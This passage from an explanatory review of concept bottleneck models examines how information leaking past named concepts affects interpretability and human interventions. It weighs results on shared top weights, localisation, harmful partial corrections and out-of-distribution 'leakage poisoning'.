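Missing concepts were an important part of the problem. When trained on all 112 concepts, the leaky models all improved under intervention even without the new loss, though the embedding model without random interventions improved only slightly.

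He found similar results on four other tasks, including one with automatically generated concepts and one with only 9 of 85 animal attributes. On the animal task, jointly trained soft models with no residual started out more accurate than independent ones, but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts. Each correction overwrote a score that carried leaked information, so L_int works best when the leaked information is outside the scores that interventions change.

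### What the largest weights show

Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the leaky model used its concepts the same way as the independent one. Both had linear label predictors, so he took the five concepts with the largest weights for each species and counted how many the two models had in common.

| Model compared with an independent model | Shared weights, out of five |
|---|---|
| Another independent model with a different random seed | 4.45 |
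| Leaky model with L_int | 4.31 |
| Leaky model without L_int | 2.01 |

With L_int, the overlap was almost as high as it was between two independent models, and he found the same pattern for lists of other lengths. He asks why people who consider the independent model interpretable shouldn't say the same of the leaky one.

The overlap shows that the two models rank the named concepts similarly, but not how much of a prediction depends on the 500 unnamed activations. Many small weights can together add more to a score than a few large ones. For example, five concepts with a weight of 2 each add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 activations with a weight of 0.1 each add 50 if every activation equals 1, even though none of the 500 would appear in the top five.

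The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its activation. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the extra activations have no fixed range. Multiplying an activation by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 would leave every prediction the same, yet could remove that weight from the top five.

The accuracies are better evidence of how much the models differ. One is right for 73.3% of birds and the other for 47.6%, so they must give different answers for at least 25.7% of the birds, however similar their largest weights are. We could measure how much the leaky model relies on the unnamed activations by swapping them between photographs, leaving the concept scores unchanged, and seeing how far accuracy falls.

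Earlier results suggest that this reliance can be heavy in concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed these models' label accuracy.

### Was localisation measured?

Espinosa Zarlenga inferred localisation in the model with 500 extra activations from the intervention results and the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions. He reported a related measurement for another model, an ordinary network that he trained with L_int but no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept scores during interventions. This network became responsive to interventions, and the 22 neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%.

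This result is striking because only the interventions linked each neuron to a concept. But ROC-AUC measures whether a neuron contains information about its concept, while localisation also depends on what the rest of the representation contains. In the four-species example, the stripes score has a ROC-AUC of 1 whether or not the residual also contains information about stripes.

The response to interventions is better evidence that the label predictor uses the named scores, since correcting scores it ignored would have no effect. The residual could still contain copies of the concepts.

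The intervention evidence is weaker for concept embedding models because of the "alignment leakage" that Parisini and colleagues described, in which the vector that matches the true concept carries extra label information. Selecting that vector could improve the label prediction even if the vector contains little information about the concept. The model with 500 extra activations avoids this problem because an intervention on it replaces a single number.

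### Harm from correct interventions

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a correct intervention can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

Their proof uses one annotated concept, C, and one unannotated factor, U. They are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, the label is C + 10U, and the encoder's prediction Ĉ is wrong 1% of the time. The residual Z is 1 when Ĉ and U differ and 0 when they match. The label predictor works out U from Ĉ and Z, then calculates the label.

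Suppose C and U are both 1, so the correct label is 11, but the encoder wrongly outputs 0 for C.

| | Concept value | Residual | Inferred U | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Correcting the concept makes the label predictor use the residual incorrectly, because the residual still depends on the encoder's mistake. Across all examples, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. The harm grows without limit as the 10 is replaced with larger numbers.

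The residual falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits. Localisation holds because Ĉ adds 1 bit about the label to what Z provides, the same amount that the true concept carries. But the condition compares only amounts of information, and Ĉ provides its bit by revealing U as well as C.

The proof shows that the two conditions can't guarantee safe interventions. This result is less of a problem for L_int, which would penalise this representation heavily. If the residual stored U directly, the error after the correction would be zero.

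### Correcting only some concepts

L_int measures the loss after someone has corrected every concept, but users will often correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested partial interventions on the bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and a residual of 32 numbers. For each trained model, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called a state harmful if the average label loss was higher than before any correction.

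Correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and reduced it by 0.0019 with L_int. Even with L_int, 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state.

That percentage overstates the problem, because even a tiny increase in loss counted as harm. The worst partial state found for each model raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, which lowers the typical probability given to the correct species by about 0.5%. The harm may have been greater for individual birds, since these losses are averages over all test photographs. Mistakes in the human annotations may also explain some of the harm, because the "correct" values came from individual photographs rather than species-level lists.

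Verghese and colleagues therefore added another loss, which penalises any increase in label loss when one more concept is corrected. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4% and the worst average harm to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed close to 78% in all three versions, but the losses made concept predictions less accurate. The mean squared error was 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with L_int alone and 0.146 with both.

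Harm tended to be greater when the chosen concepts left more of the label unexplained. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of predicted concepts and residuals. An intervention changes the concepts but not the residuals, so it can create combinations that were rare or absent in training. This can happen even with a complete concept set, if someone corrects one concept but not related ones.

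### Interventions on unfamiliar data

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that leaky models can fail to improve properly under intervention when inputs differ from the training data, even if they respond well to interventions on familiar images. They call this effect "leakage poisoning".

Suppose noise damages a photograph, and someone corrects every concept. An independently trained model without a side channel predicts the label from the corrected values alone, so it gives the same answer as it would for a clean photograph. A model with 500 extra activations also uses those activations, which still come from the damaged photograph. In a concept embedding model, each correction selects the right vector, but the network computed that vector from the damaged photograph.

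Leaked information can help a model with familiar images but interfere with corrections on unfamiliar ones. MixCEM is designed to reduce this problem by using leaked information only when the input resembles the training data.

In his 2026 defence, Espinosa Zarlenga calls concerns about safety legitimate and doesn't try to refute them. He argues that shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in training but fail elsewhere, are a problem for neural networks in general. That is true, but leakage poisoning makes it harder to correct a model through its concepts, an ability ordinary networks don't offer. His results on familiar birds therefore don't resolve the concern about a medical model that is moved to a new hospital.

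### Are partial explanations enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leaky model's concepts still explain part of each prediction, even if the model relies on unnamed information. Human experts also give partial explanations. When the concept set is incomplete, he sees no reason to prefer a model without leakage, which would be much less accurate and, in his view, could not explain its predictions any better.

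This reply doesn't distinguish explaining the label from explaining the model's answer. An incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to a species. But if a model predicts the species only from 22 hard concepts, those concepts and the label predictor fully determine its answer, so a user can find out which concepts led to a mistake. In the leaky model, the cause may lie in the unnamed activations.

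*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, defines a model as interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning, applied to the same inputs translated into human terms, always leads to the same result as the model. If the results match for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable. By this definition, users may find a leaky model easy to understand when the named concepts are enough to identify a bird, and hard to understand otherwise. An average over all birds would hide this difference, so users would also need to know when the explanation is incomplete.

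### Is inter-concept leakage ever acceptable?

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* argues that task leakage can be useful if it is well controlled and the concepts are incomplete, but that inter-concept leakage is "always undesirable" because it harms alignment. For example, if a score for "red" also changes with whether an object is edible, the name "red" no longer describes the score properly.

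The later definition of benign leakage is slightly more permissive because it allows a concept to be copied elsewhere if that concept adds nothing to predicting the label. Localisation still fails if one concept's residual copies another concept that the label predictor needs, because the second concept's own score then adds too little to the prediction.

Parisini and colleagues note that inter-concept leakage may also act as a form of error correction, by giving the label predictor another source of information when a concept prediction is poor. For example, if the tail score is wrong but the fur score also contains information about the tail, the model may still identify the animal. But if someone corrects the tail score, the information in the fur score stays the same and may contradict the correction. Whether the redundancy is worth having therefore depends on whether people will use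 the model mainly for its predictions or will also need to correct its concepts.
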